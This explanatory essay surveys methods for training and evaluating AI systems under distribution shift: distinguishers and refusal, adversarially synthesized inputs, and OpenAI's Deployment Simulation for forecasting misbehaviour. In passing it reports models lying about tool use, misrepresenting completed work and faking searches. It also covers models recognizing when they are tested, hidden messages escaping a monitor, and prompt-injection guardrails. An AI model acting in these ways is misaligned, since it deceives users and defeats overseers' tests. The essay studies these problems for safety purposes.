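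Calibration alone is too weak a requirement, because a distinguisher that outputs 50% for every input is perfectly calibrated and accepts everything. Christiano therefore required the distinguisher to be as good as the actor at telling training inputs from deployment inputs.

The derivation requires a little more than that, because an actor can also fail on a difference it doesn't notice. A network that can't tell dogs from cats will call a dog a cat, and a distinguisher that can't tell them apart either won't flag the dog. The ratio of deployment to training probability has to be right on the inputs where the actor and the overseer disagree.

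*Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* (Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues, 2021) uses an argument from cryptography to show that efficient algorithms cannot always estimate the ratio accurately for every input. Suppose the training inputs are random strings of bits, and the deployment inputs are either also random or come from a secure pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long string that looks random. The true ratio is 1 for every string in the first case, but extremely large for every string the generator produces in the second. No efficient algorithm can tell from samples which case it is in, so none can estimate the ratios.

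Gopalan and colleagues instead require the ratios to be right on average for a chosen collection of sets of inputs. Their condition, multicalibration, applies to a division of all inputs into groups, each with one estimated ratio. Within each group, that ratio must be about right on average for the inputs from each chosen set. If the inputs on which the actor errs form one of the chosen sets, the 99-to-1 argument holds approximately, because it can be applied to each group separately. But the developers don't know that set in advance, because they have no labels for the deployment inputs.

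Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) address the same difficulty in *Beyond Perturbations* by using disagreements between classifiers. They consider actors that separate two classes with a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. A distinguisher of the same kind can miss a dense cluster of deployment inputs close to the training data, even though the actor may misclassify the whole cluster. Their unsupervised algorithm looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but often disagree on the deployment inputs, and refuses to classify the inputs on which they disagree. When they trained a system on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on both cases, a simple version of this algorithm achieved high accuracy and refused mostly capitals.

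All of these results assume that an input's correct label is the same in training and deployment. If the correct answer has changed for 5% of deployment inputs and the system accepts them all, the error can exceed the bound by up to five percentage points. Even an ideal distinguisher can't detect this change when the inputs themselves look the same.

### Testing a whole collection

A distinguisher can also answer a more general question, whether two collections of inputs differ at all. Statisticians call a method for this a two-sample test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, studied a version that uses a classifier:

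1. Label the inputs from one collection 0 and an equal number from the other 1.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest.
4. Measure its accuracy on those set aside.
5. Calculate how likely such an accuracy would be if the collections had the same distribution.

If the distributions match, the accuracy should be close to 50%. With 1,000 inputs set aside, it would exceed about 52.6% by chance only 5% of the time. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a 94% chance of detecting the difference with 1,000 inputs and a 26% chance with 100. In one experiment, a small neural network detected the difference between two collections of machine learning papers on different subjects in every trial, with between 138 and 394 papers set aside. When both collections were on the same subject, it wrongly detected a difference in 0.2% of trials.

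This kind of test can easily miss a rare new kind of input. Suppose one deployment input in 1,000 is of a kthat never occurred in training, and everything else is unchanged. Even the best possible classifier would be only 50.05% accurate, and by the same formula the developers would need to set aside almost 11 million inputs to have a 95% chance of detecting the difference. The individual inputs may still be easy to recognize, so a distinguisher that has learned the new kind can refuse each one. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend looking at the classifier's probabilities for individual inputs, because these show where the two collections differ.

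Large collections often fail the test for harmless reasons. Liu and He trained a network to tell which of three large image datasets a picture came from. All three contain varied pictures from the internet, and people find the task hard, but the network was right on 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. To avoid flagging harmless differences, *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm to test only for differences that could cause errors.

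### A bound on the error in deployment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, connected a distinguisher's accuracy to the actor's error rate without any refusals. They call the training distribution the source, S, and the deployment distribution the target, T. For every classifier h in a class H, such as all linear classifiers, they proved that

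ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

There is also a term for estimating d from finite samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The first term, ε_S(h), is the error rate in training. The second measures how much the training and deployment inputs differ in ways that affect classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers disagree at some rate in training and at some rate in deployment, and half of d is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs.

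The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of training and deployment error that any single classifier in H can achieve. The proof compares h with the classifier that achieves it, h*. In deployment, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. They disagree at a rate at most ½d higher in deployment than in training, and their disagreement rate in training is at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

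Developers can estimate the divergence d by training a distinguisher to tell unlabelled training inputs from unlabelled deployment inputs. If the two kinds of input are equally common and the distinguisher's accuracy is a, the estimate of ½d is 2a − 1. An accuracy of 50% adds nothing to the bound, and 60% adds 20 percentage points. Strictly, the distinguisher should be the best one in a class that can represent any disagreement between two classifiers in H, the same richer class that Goldwasser and colleagues needed. A simpler distinguisher gives too low an estimate.

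λ depends on the labels, and no matching of inputs can remove it. Suppose the inputs in training and deployment are identical, but the correct answer has changed for a fifth of them. Any classifier is wrong about each of those in one place or the other, so λ is at least 20%. A two-sample test on the inputs would find no difference, and an actor with a perfect training record would fail on one input in five. Ben-David and colleagues point out that estimating λ requires labelled deployment inputs, and that developers with enough of those would not need to adapt a classifier from another source.

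Trying to match the inputs can even increase λ. Some methods train a network to represent training and deployment inputs so similarly that a distinguisher can't separate them. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment in which the best joint error was much higher on such representations than on those of an ordinary pretrained network, presumably because the matching had discarded information that the task required.

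The bound is often too loose to use as a forecast. In the example with types A and B, half the divergence can be 39 percentage points, so the bound is at least 40.4%, while the true error rate is 16.6%. Ben-David and colleagues found the bound similarly loose when they trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one kind of product and tested them on clothing reviews. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance from clothing was already well above ½. The distance was still useful for ranking products, since those further from clothing gave higher error rates. Ben-David and colleagues' theory also implies that, with values chosen to resemble this experiment, developers with more than about 3,130 labelled target reviews do better to ignore the source reviews, however many there are.

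### Refusing too much

Christiano himself objected that the distinguisher may refuse too often. It would automatically refuse any observation that shows a calendar, because in training the calendar never agrees with the tag. P(x) is then zero and the distinguisher can be almost certain, so raising the threshold to 99.9% would not help. Yet the date is irrelevant to most decisions, and a person could easily ignore it.

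The distinguisher's task doesn't require it to separate differences that matter from those that don't. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that their unsupervised algorithm may refuse inputs unnecessarily. A second version, which uses the training labels, starts with one classifier that fits them and refuses an input only if another classifier that also fits them gives a different answer. If every classifier that fits the labels ignores the calendar, the system accepts the observation. But a large neural network can represent almost any rule, including one that matches every training label and reverses its answer whenever the calendar agrees with the tag. With such a flexible class of classifiers, the second version could refuse the observation too.

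Refusals are also harder to manage in the middle of a task. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended the label-based method to systems that imitate an expert over many steps. The learner sees the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the situations in the new one. It follows one policy that fits all the demonstrations, and stops when any of a small set of other policies that also fit them would act differently. Goel and colleagues proved that, with enough data, such a learner rarely stops in the training environment and does almost as well as the expert in the new one until it stops. Their example is a car that has learned to drive on dry roads and pulls over in a blizzard. The guarantee covers only performance before the stop, so it doesn't account for the danger of stopping on a motorway in those conditions.

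The changes that most concerned Christiano could make the system refuse most of its work. If a new AI assistant leaves recognizable traces in every email people write with it, a good distinguisher that has learned to recognize such changes will identify all those emails as deployment inputs on the day the assistant is released, and the system will refuse to handle them. Developers can use the censor to hide these traces from the actor, or train the actor on inputs that already contain them.

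## Generating inputs that pass for deployment inputs

Christiano's third proposal on Arbital is to have another model, the synthesizer, produce the day's inputs in advance. The synthesizer's reward for each input is the probability the distinguisher assigns to that input coming from deployment.

On the morning of day N, the synthesizer produces inputs tagged "day N". The distinguisher scores them, and training adjusts the synthesizer to raise those scores. The overseer labels the resulting inputs, and the actor trains on them before the day's real decisions begin. The synthesized inputs also become training-class examples for the distinguisher. If they share a telltale flaw, the distinguisher can learn to recognize it and score them lower, so the synthesizer scores higher without it.

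This could solve the calendar problem. Inputs whose calendars match the tag score highly at first, and the synthesizer can make them by changing the date on an old calendar. Once the training data include enough of them, a matching calendar is no longer evidence of deployment, and the system stops refusing observations with one. The definition of correct behaviour also becomes less hypothetical, because inputs similar to the day's real ones now appear in training.

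Christiano thought the procedure would be extremely effective if the synthesizer could learn to sample from the deployment distribution well enough to fool the distinguisher, but that learning to do so might be quite difficult.

### The game behind generative adversarial networks

The arrangement closely resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into samples such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a picture is real. The two networks train in alternation, and the paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

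For a given synthesizer, the best possible distinguisher gives input x the probability

D(x) = p_deploy(x) / (p_deploy(x) + p_synth(x))

where p_deploy(x) is the probability of x in deployment and p_synth(x) its probability among synthesized inputs. This is the earlier formula for an ideal distinguisher, applied to a training set that consists entirely of synthesized inputs. It follows from the standard scoring rule, under which input x contributes p_deploy(x) · log D(x) + p_synth(x) · log(1 − D(x)) to the distinguisher's expected score. That sum is largest when D(x) equals the ratio above.

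If the two distributions are identical, D(x) is ½ for every input. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that an exact match is the generator's only optimum. They also proved that the generator converges to it if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the steps are small enough. For the convergence proof, they assumed that the generator's distribution can be adjusted freely, and they acknowledged that the proof doesn't cover real neural networks.

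A GAN's task is also easier than that of Christiano's synthesizer, because samples from the distribution it imitates are already available. On the morning of day N, no real inputs from day N are available yet, so the distinguisher has to evaluate synthesized inputs using what it learned from earlier days about how inputs relate to their tags.

### An example with three kinds of input

Suppose 70% of deployment inputs are coding tasks, 25% are chats, and 5% are multi-agent inputs, in which the system receives messages from other AI agents. If the synthesizer makes only coding inputs, each scores 0.7 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.41. The first multi-agent input would score 1, because until then such inputs have occurred only in deployment. The synthesizer therefore has a strong incentive to make more of them. Their score falls as they become more common and reaches 0.5 when they make up 5% of synthesized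 inputs, the same share as in deployment.

The table gives the best distinguisher's output for each kind of input, and the synthesizer's average score, for four different mixes.

| Synthesized mix (coding / chat / multi-agent) | Coding | Chat | Multi-agent | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 0.41 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 74% / 26% / 0% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 70% / 25% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
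| a third of each | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.41 |

The average score against the best distinguisher can't exceed 0.5, and only an exact match reaches it. But a synthesizer that omits multi-agent inputs still averages 0.49, so developers who watch only the average could easily overlook the gap. An equal mix of all three kinds scores 0.41, the same as coding inputs alone, even though the equal mix would give the actor many examples of every kind. The payoff rewards matching how often each kind occurs in deployment, which differs from coverage, the share of those kinds that appear in the training data.

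Refusals are an equally poor guide to coverage. With a 99% threshold, the system stops refusing multi-agent inputs once they make up about 0.05% of the synthesized data, or five examples in 10,000. That may be far too few for the actor to learn from.

### How kinds of input go missing

The incentive to fill gaps depends on how well the distinguisher can detect them. Suppose it can't tell multi-agent inputs from coding inputs, perhaps because both are full of code, and so treats them as a single kind that makes up 75% of deployment. If the synthesizer produces 75% coding inputs and 25% chats, the distinguisher gives every input a score of 0.5. It also gives 0.5 to real multi-agent inputs when they arrive, so the system accepts them even though the actor has never trained on one.

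An outdated distinguisher causes a different problem. Suppose it trains against the coding-only synthesizer and then stops learning. Multi-agent inputs continue to score 1 however many the synthesizer makes, so it can maximize its payoff by making nothing else. If the distinguisher then retrains on only the latest output, multi-agent inputs drop to 0.05 and coding inputs rise to 1, and the synthesizer may swing back. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator that trains too long against an unchanged discriminator may lose its variety, which they called "the Helvetica scenario". Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an Arbital article that presents a method for imitating people as an elaboration of GANs, mentions experimental evidence that the two learners must remain roughly equal in ability.

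Even a discriminator that keeps learning can miss a lack of variety if it is too small. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proved that a generator whose distribution is far from the target can still fool the discriminator. A discriminator of limited size can compute only a limited range of functions, and each of these has nearly the same average over a moderately large sample of real images as over the full distribution. A generator that produces only the images in such a sample will therefore fool every discriminator of that size. For a discriminator with n parameters, a number of distinct images proportional to n log n / ε² is enough to bring the generator within ε of a perfect result.

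Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether this happens in practice. Their test uses the birthday paradox: a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two who share a birthday. Similarly, if a generator can produce N equally likely images, duplicates become likely in a sample of about √N. Arora and Zhang drew batches of generated faces, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and looked for duplicates among them. With two types of GAN, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests that each GAN could produce fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, compared with more than 200,000 in the training set. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the generators were not simply memorizing.

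For another GAN, trained on small photographs, it took batches of 500 images for an aeroplane to be repeated but only 50 for a car or a frog, so variety can differ greatly between kinds of input. In a rough experiment, variety increased almost in proportion to the discriminator's size, then levelled off. Developers could apply the same test to synthesized emails or conversations, since it requires only the synthesizer's output and someone to compare the most similar pairs. The test can reveal repetition but not missing kinds of input, so a synthesizer that produced endlessly varied coding tasks and no multi-agent inputs would pass.

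*Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) shows that discriminators designed for a particular family of generators can in principle reduce such omissions. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text, cautions that a discriminator may find little difference between two distributions either because they are close or because it is too weak.

### What an imperfect match guarantees

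Suppose the synthesizer's distribution is close to the deployment distribution but not identical. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ Σ |p_deploy(x) − p_synth(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) between the synthesized and deployment input distributions ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no inputs in common. For any loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output, the actor's average loss in deployment differs from its average loss on synthesized inputs by at most TV.

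Arora and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in average value for any function in a chosen class. If the class contains every function with values between 0 and 1, this is the total variation distance. The actor's loss is one of those functions, so its average can't differ between the two distributions by more than that distance. In practice, a distinguisher searches a much smaller class. Unless that class is rich enough, failing to find a difference doesn't show that the total variation distance is small.

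In the three-type example, TV is 0.30 for the coding-only mix and 0.05 for the mix that lacks only multi-agent inputs. If the actor fails on 0.1% of the synthesized inputs in the second mix, it may fail on up to 5.1% of deployment inputs.

At a total variation distance of 0.02, the best possible distinguisher would be right only 51% of the time, but 2% of a million decisions a day is still 20,000. Suppose one deployment input in 1,000 gives the actor an opportunity to do something catastrophic, such as deleting a customer's records. If the synthesizer never generates these inputs but matches deployment otherwise, the distance is only 0.001. The actor could fail on every such input, 1,000 times a day, without violating the bound. A distance of 0.02 would allow 20 times as many failures. Like a random sample, a close match limits only the average error, so developers have to include the rare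 dangerous inputs deliberately.

### Refining simulated images

Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, used an adversarial game to improve training data for a practical task, estimating where a person is looking from an image of an eye. Simulated eyes come with exact labels, because the program sets the direction of the gaze. But networks trained on them make larger errors on real photographs. Shrivastava and colleagues trained a "refiner" network to alter each simulated image so as to minimize

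−log D(refined image) + λ · |refined image − simulated image|

where D is the probability that the discriminator considers the image real. The first term rewards realism. The second penalizes changes to the pixels, with a strength set by λ, so that the gaze label stays correct. In a check of 100 images, refinement moved the pupil by an average of 1.1 pixels in eyes 55 pixels wide.

Ten people who tried to tell refined images from real ones were right 51.7% of the time, compared with 81% for unrefined images. Refinement reduced the average gaze error from 11.2 to 7.8 degrees, and the best earlier method had an error of 9.9. When the discriminator trained only on the refiner's latest images, however, the error was 12.2 degrees, worse than with no refinement. The refiner had reintroduced flaws that the discriminator no longer detected. Shrivastava and colleagues solved this by keeping a store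 of earlier refined images and drawing half the discriminator's refined examples from it. Christiano's distinguisher similarly trains on data from all previous days.

In a second task, locating the joints of a hand, a network trained on refined images came within five pixels of the truth in 72.4% of cases, slightly below the 74.5% it achieved with real labelled images. With three times as many refined images, the figure rose to 83.3%. Enough slightly unrealistic data can therefore train a better network than a smaller set of real data. But the refiner for the gaze task was trained on 214,000 unlabelled photographs from the same collection that Shrivastava and colleagues used for testing. Their results show that a generator can match a distribution when it is trained on examples from it, which is easier than matching a new one.

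### Covering the target instead of matching it

Robotics researchers often use a different approach called domain randomization. They vary a simulation so widely that the real world should seem like another variation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate simple objects on a table. They gave every surface random colours, gradients or checks, and varied the lights, camera position and other objects on the table. On 480 webcam images, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

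Any competent distinguisher could tell these garish scenes from photographs, so a synthesizer would get almost no reward for producing them. They were still good training data because the network couldn't use colour or texture to find the object and had to rely on shape and size.

Covering every kind of input can also give a better guarantee than closely matching the deployment mix. Suppose the training mix has equal shares of coding, chat and multi-agent inputs, and the synthesized inputs are accurate within each kind. The total variation distance is 0.37, much higher than the 0.05 for the mix with no multi-agent inputs. But no kind of input is more than 2.1 times as common in deployment as in training (0.70 / 0.33). By the ratio argument used for the distinguisher's threshold, an actor with an error rate of 0.1% in training has an error rate of at most 0.21% in deployment, compared with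 up to 5.1% for the mix with no multi-agent inputs. The drawback is that training includes more of the rare inputs and fewer of the common ones.

The ratio argument doesn't apply to Tobin and colleagues' experiment, where real photographs were unlike any of the training images, so the evidence for transfer there is purely experimental. Developers also need some idea of which real conditions to cover. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that engineers usually begin by calibrating the simulator against the real system, so that the random variations will include real conditions.

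In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI automated the choice of how much to vary the simulation. Their algorithm starts with one simulated environment and tests the model at the edge of each parameter's range, such as the strongest gravity or the largest cube. It widens the range if the model does well there and narrows it if the model does badly, so the environments get harder as the model improves.

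Randomization reduced the vision system's average error in the cube's orientation on real images from 129 degrees to 7.8, while increasing its error in simulation from 4 degrees to 6.5. For the system that controlled the robot hand, Akkaya and colleagues compared ranges chosen manually with ranges found by the algorithm, in ten trials each on the real robot. With manual ranges, the robot never completed even half of a standard scramble, a task as difficult as solving half of the puzzle. The best system trained with automatic ranges completed half the scramble in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%. However, it had trained for months. A system trained with automatic ranges for only two weeks, the same time as the system with manual ranges, also failed every time.

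The best system could still turn the cube when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, though training had included none of these. Its network had a memory and seems to have learned to adjust to the conditions it met, since in simulation it became faster over the first few moves. That suggests one way to handle inputs that developers haven't predicted. But the project used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, and while a robot can drop a cube many times as it adapts, an AI system with access to a bank account may not be able to make repeated mistakes.

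### Forecasting the next period

If inputs change in a regular way over time, developers can extend the trend to generate future ones. In *Foresee What You Will Learn*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to transform data from one period into data that resembles the next. The model transformed a network's internal representations of the inputs rather than the inputs themselves, and each transformed example kept its original label. To test a transformation, they trained a classifier on transformed data from period t and measured its accuracy on real data from period t+1. After training on past periods, the model transformed the latest data into a forecast of data from the next, unobserved period.

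The method works very well when the trend is simple. In one artificial dataset, the boundary between two classes rotated by 12 degrees each period. Ordinary training reached 59.2% accuracy on the next period, while the forecasting method reached 99.6%. The improvement was much smaller on real data. Accuracy rose from 90.3% to 94.9% for a century of American school portraits, from 71.2% to 74.1% for eye diseases in patients of increasing age, and from 96.6% to 98.3% for images from traffic cameras.

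Forecasts also quickly lose accuracy as they extend further ahead. Zeng and colleagues trained on handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 75 degrees in steps of 15, and tested on the next three steps. Accuracy was 92.3% at 90 degrees, 77.0% at 105 and 55.8% at 120. Ordinary training did worse, with 81.0%, 56.5% and 39.9%. Christiano's daily routine would need forecasts only one step ahead, which is the easiest case. But Zeng and colleagues assume that the same pattern of change continues from each period to the next, and say forecasting is impossible otherwise. The release of a new AI assistant may break that pattern.

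### Language models as generator and distinguisher

Developers can now ask a large language model to write realistic inputs, which removes much of the difficulty Christiano foresaw in generating them. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) used this approach at JPMorgan Chase to train small guardrail models, which screen the messages users send to a chatbot. They had plenty of harmless messages from real users but few examples of misuse.

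The generator is a language model that receives some of the harmless messages and a description of what the guardrail should block. It writes messages that fit the description but otherwise resemble those of real users. A second language model, the discriminator, receives one real and one generated message, decides which is which, and explains its choice. An optimizer then uses the explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt. The cycle repeats until it reaches a limit or the prompt stops improving.

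Lakara and colleagues tested the guardrails only on real messages that people had labelled. They compared training on data from the full cycle with training on data from a single pass through the generator. The table gives macro F1, which reflects both missed violations and false alarms and weights the safe and unsafe classes equally.

| Guardrail | One pass | Full cycle | GPT-5.2 with a prompt |
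|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (attempts to override the chatbot's instructions) | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Off-topic messages | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

The adversarial cycle helped in both cases, but the off-topic guardrail remained weak. Its accuracy was 76%, while a guardrail that approved everything would have scored 77%, because 154 of the 200 test messages were safe. Unlike such a guardrail, it did catch some violations. The tests were also small, with 46 off-topic messages and 114 prompt injections.

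Every generated message broke the rules and every real one was harmless, so the easiest way for the discriminator to tell them apart was to look for harmful content. When Lakara and colleagues let the optimizer rewrite the discriminator's prompt too, the prompt soon changed from judging writing style to identifying unsafe messages. A generator optimized to pass that discriminator would have learned to write harmless messages instead of the harmful ones it was meant to produce. They therefore kept the discriminator's prompt fixed, which risked letting the generator exploit weaknesses the discriminator could never correct. The same problem arises whenever developers want realistic examples of something that rarely occurs, because its presence is evidence that an example is synthetic.

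Lakara and colleagues also describe a 2025 system by Ilin and colleagues that uses the guardrail itself as the discriminator. A generator produces new variations of human-written examples, and the guardrail trains on the resulting difficult cases. The system targets general harms such as toxic language, not the rules of a particular application.

Text that passes for real can still teach a model something unintended. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives the example of a system that learns to imitate people's photographs of cat drawings but hides messages in its own. If the distinguisher can't detect the messages, training doesn't discourage them. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) rewarded a generator for how each text affected the model trained on it, not for realism. When they trained GPT-2 on the generator's paraphrases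 of Wikipedia articles, the changes to its weights contained a readable QR code. The experiment shows that developers can't judge the effect of synthesized data just by reading it. However, the generator learned to produce the QR code only because it was rewarded for doing so, and a synthesizer rewarded for realism has no such incentive.

### When a synthesizer can anticipate new inputs

The distinguisher has no basis for rewarding the synthesizer when it correctly predicts an entirely new kind of input. For example, before the first multi-agent input arrives, p_deploy and p_synth are both zero for such inputs, and the formula gives 0/0. A real distinguisher would still output some number, but it would depend on how the distinguisher happened to generalize, and it might well penalize an accurate prediction as unrealistic. So the game can make inputs that resemble past ones more realistic,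 but ideas for new kinds of input have to come from outside it.

Developers can sometimes predict future inputs from a trend, as with dates, seasons and the rotating digits. In other cases, they know what is coming and can describe it. A company that plans to connect its customer service system to other firms' AI agents knows that the system will receive multi-agent inputs. A language model can write plausible examples from a description, as the generator in Fence does for misuse. For changes caused by a new AI system, which worried Christiano most, the developers of that system can also run it before release and collect its outputs. This gives them realistic examples of its writing, but not of how millions of people will use it or how spammers will respond.

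A synthesizer cannot produce some inputs, such as tomorrow's news, a competitor's unannounced product, or a valid signature made with someone else's secret key. For these, the developers must rely on wide coverage, refusal or the censor. Christiano left open whether even a synthesizer that can modify stored inputs from earlier days could anticipate the next day's data without removing information that the actor needs.

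## Rebuilding inputs from past deployment traffic

Christiano suggested making the synthesizer's task easier by giving it inputs from previous days to modify. An old customer email, for example, already has realistic wording and formatting, so perhaps only its dates and product names need changing.

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is the most thoroughly measured attempt to reproduce deployment inputs from old ones. The method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), replays old conversations with a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave. OpenAI built it for evaluation, not training, and it leaves the text of the old conversations unchanged. But the paper also measures how well past inputs can stand in for future ones, which matters just as much for training.

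### The procedure

The method has five steps:

1. The developers draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest. The part they keep is called a prefix.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of real use.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
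4. The developers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and measure its rate in the simulated replies. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The simulation covers a single reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

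Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies. They also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

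The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which were blind but not made entirely in advance.

### How accurate the forecasts were

One comparison tested Deployment Simulation against OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. These prompts cover only disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six errors for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where the prompts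 produced no violations from any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, Deployment Simulation was correct in 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 out of 10. Over all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, Deployment Simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The forecasts also track the size of the rates. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates was 0.91. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 times in 100,000.

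However, a high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others. Using the published rates for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88, while assuming that rates have not changed since GPT-5.2 gives 0.87. Williams and colleagues had predicted that Deployment Simulation would beat this assumption, but it did not. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, though its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

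The score for each category is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of failures observed in N replies. A lower score is better. Errors on common kinds of misbehaviour can affect the average far more than errors on rare ones, and two categories largely decided the result. Rates in the table are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
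|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it also predicted a large fall in fabricated facts that did not happen. Excluding the fabricated-facts category would reverse the overall result. In the registered analysis, the average favoured the simulation, though not significantly, but a copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate for that category at 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error removed the simulation's advantage.

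The simulation was more useful when rates had changed substantially. It was more accurate than assuming unchanged rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were similar to GPT-5.2's, and the simulation has some constant biases, which matter most when the real change is small.

### The largest miss and its cause

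Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4. The rate tripled instead, to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Such an error could come from either of two sources. People may have started asking GPT-5.4 for different things, so that prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment were out of date. Or the simulated environment may have differed from the real one, for example in how its tools worked. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own deployment. If r(A→B) is the rate at which model A misbehaves on prefixes from model B's deployment, then

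forecast / observed = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / observed]

Only the prefixes differ in the first factor, so it measures the effect of using older ones. The second compares simulated and real replies to inputs from the same period, so it measures errors in the environment. The two can partly cancel out if one is too high and the other too low.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If it had been perfect, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software ChatGPT uses. They have since corrected this difference.

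The GPT-5.2 conversations were from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, and the real GPT-5.4 conversations were from 12 to 26 March. The prefixes therefore remained a fairly good source of realistic inputs despite a gap of at least 40 days and a change of model. More recent prefixes might work even better. For the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between models, although changes to ChatGPT's hidden instructions make this comparison uncertain.

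### Whether a model can recognize the simulation

A forecast is of little use if the model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognize that it is being tested. In the first of two realism tests, Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from real use or from an evaluation.

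It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests as evaluations. These tests included programming tasks, a mathematics competition and scenarios designed to reveal scheming. Most giveaways were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". It also classified 5.38% of real conversations as evaluations, largely because people try out ChatGPT's abilities and ask for help with schoolwork. Williams and colleagues report a rate of 5.12% for simulated conversations.

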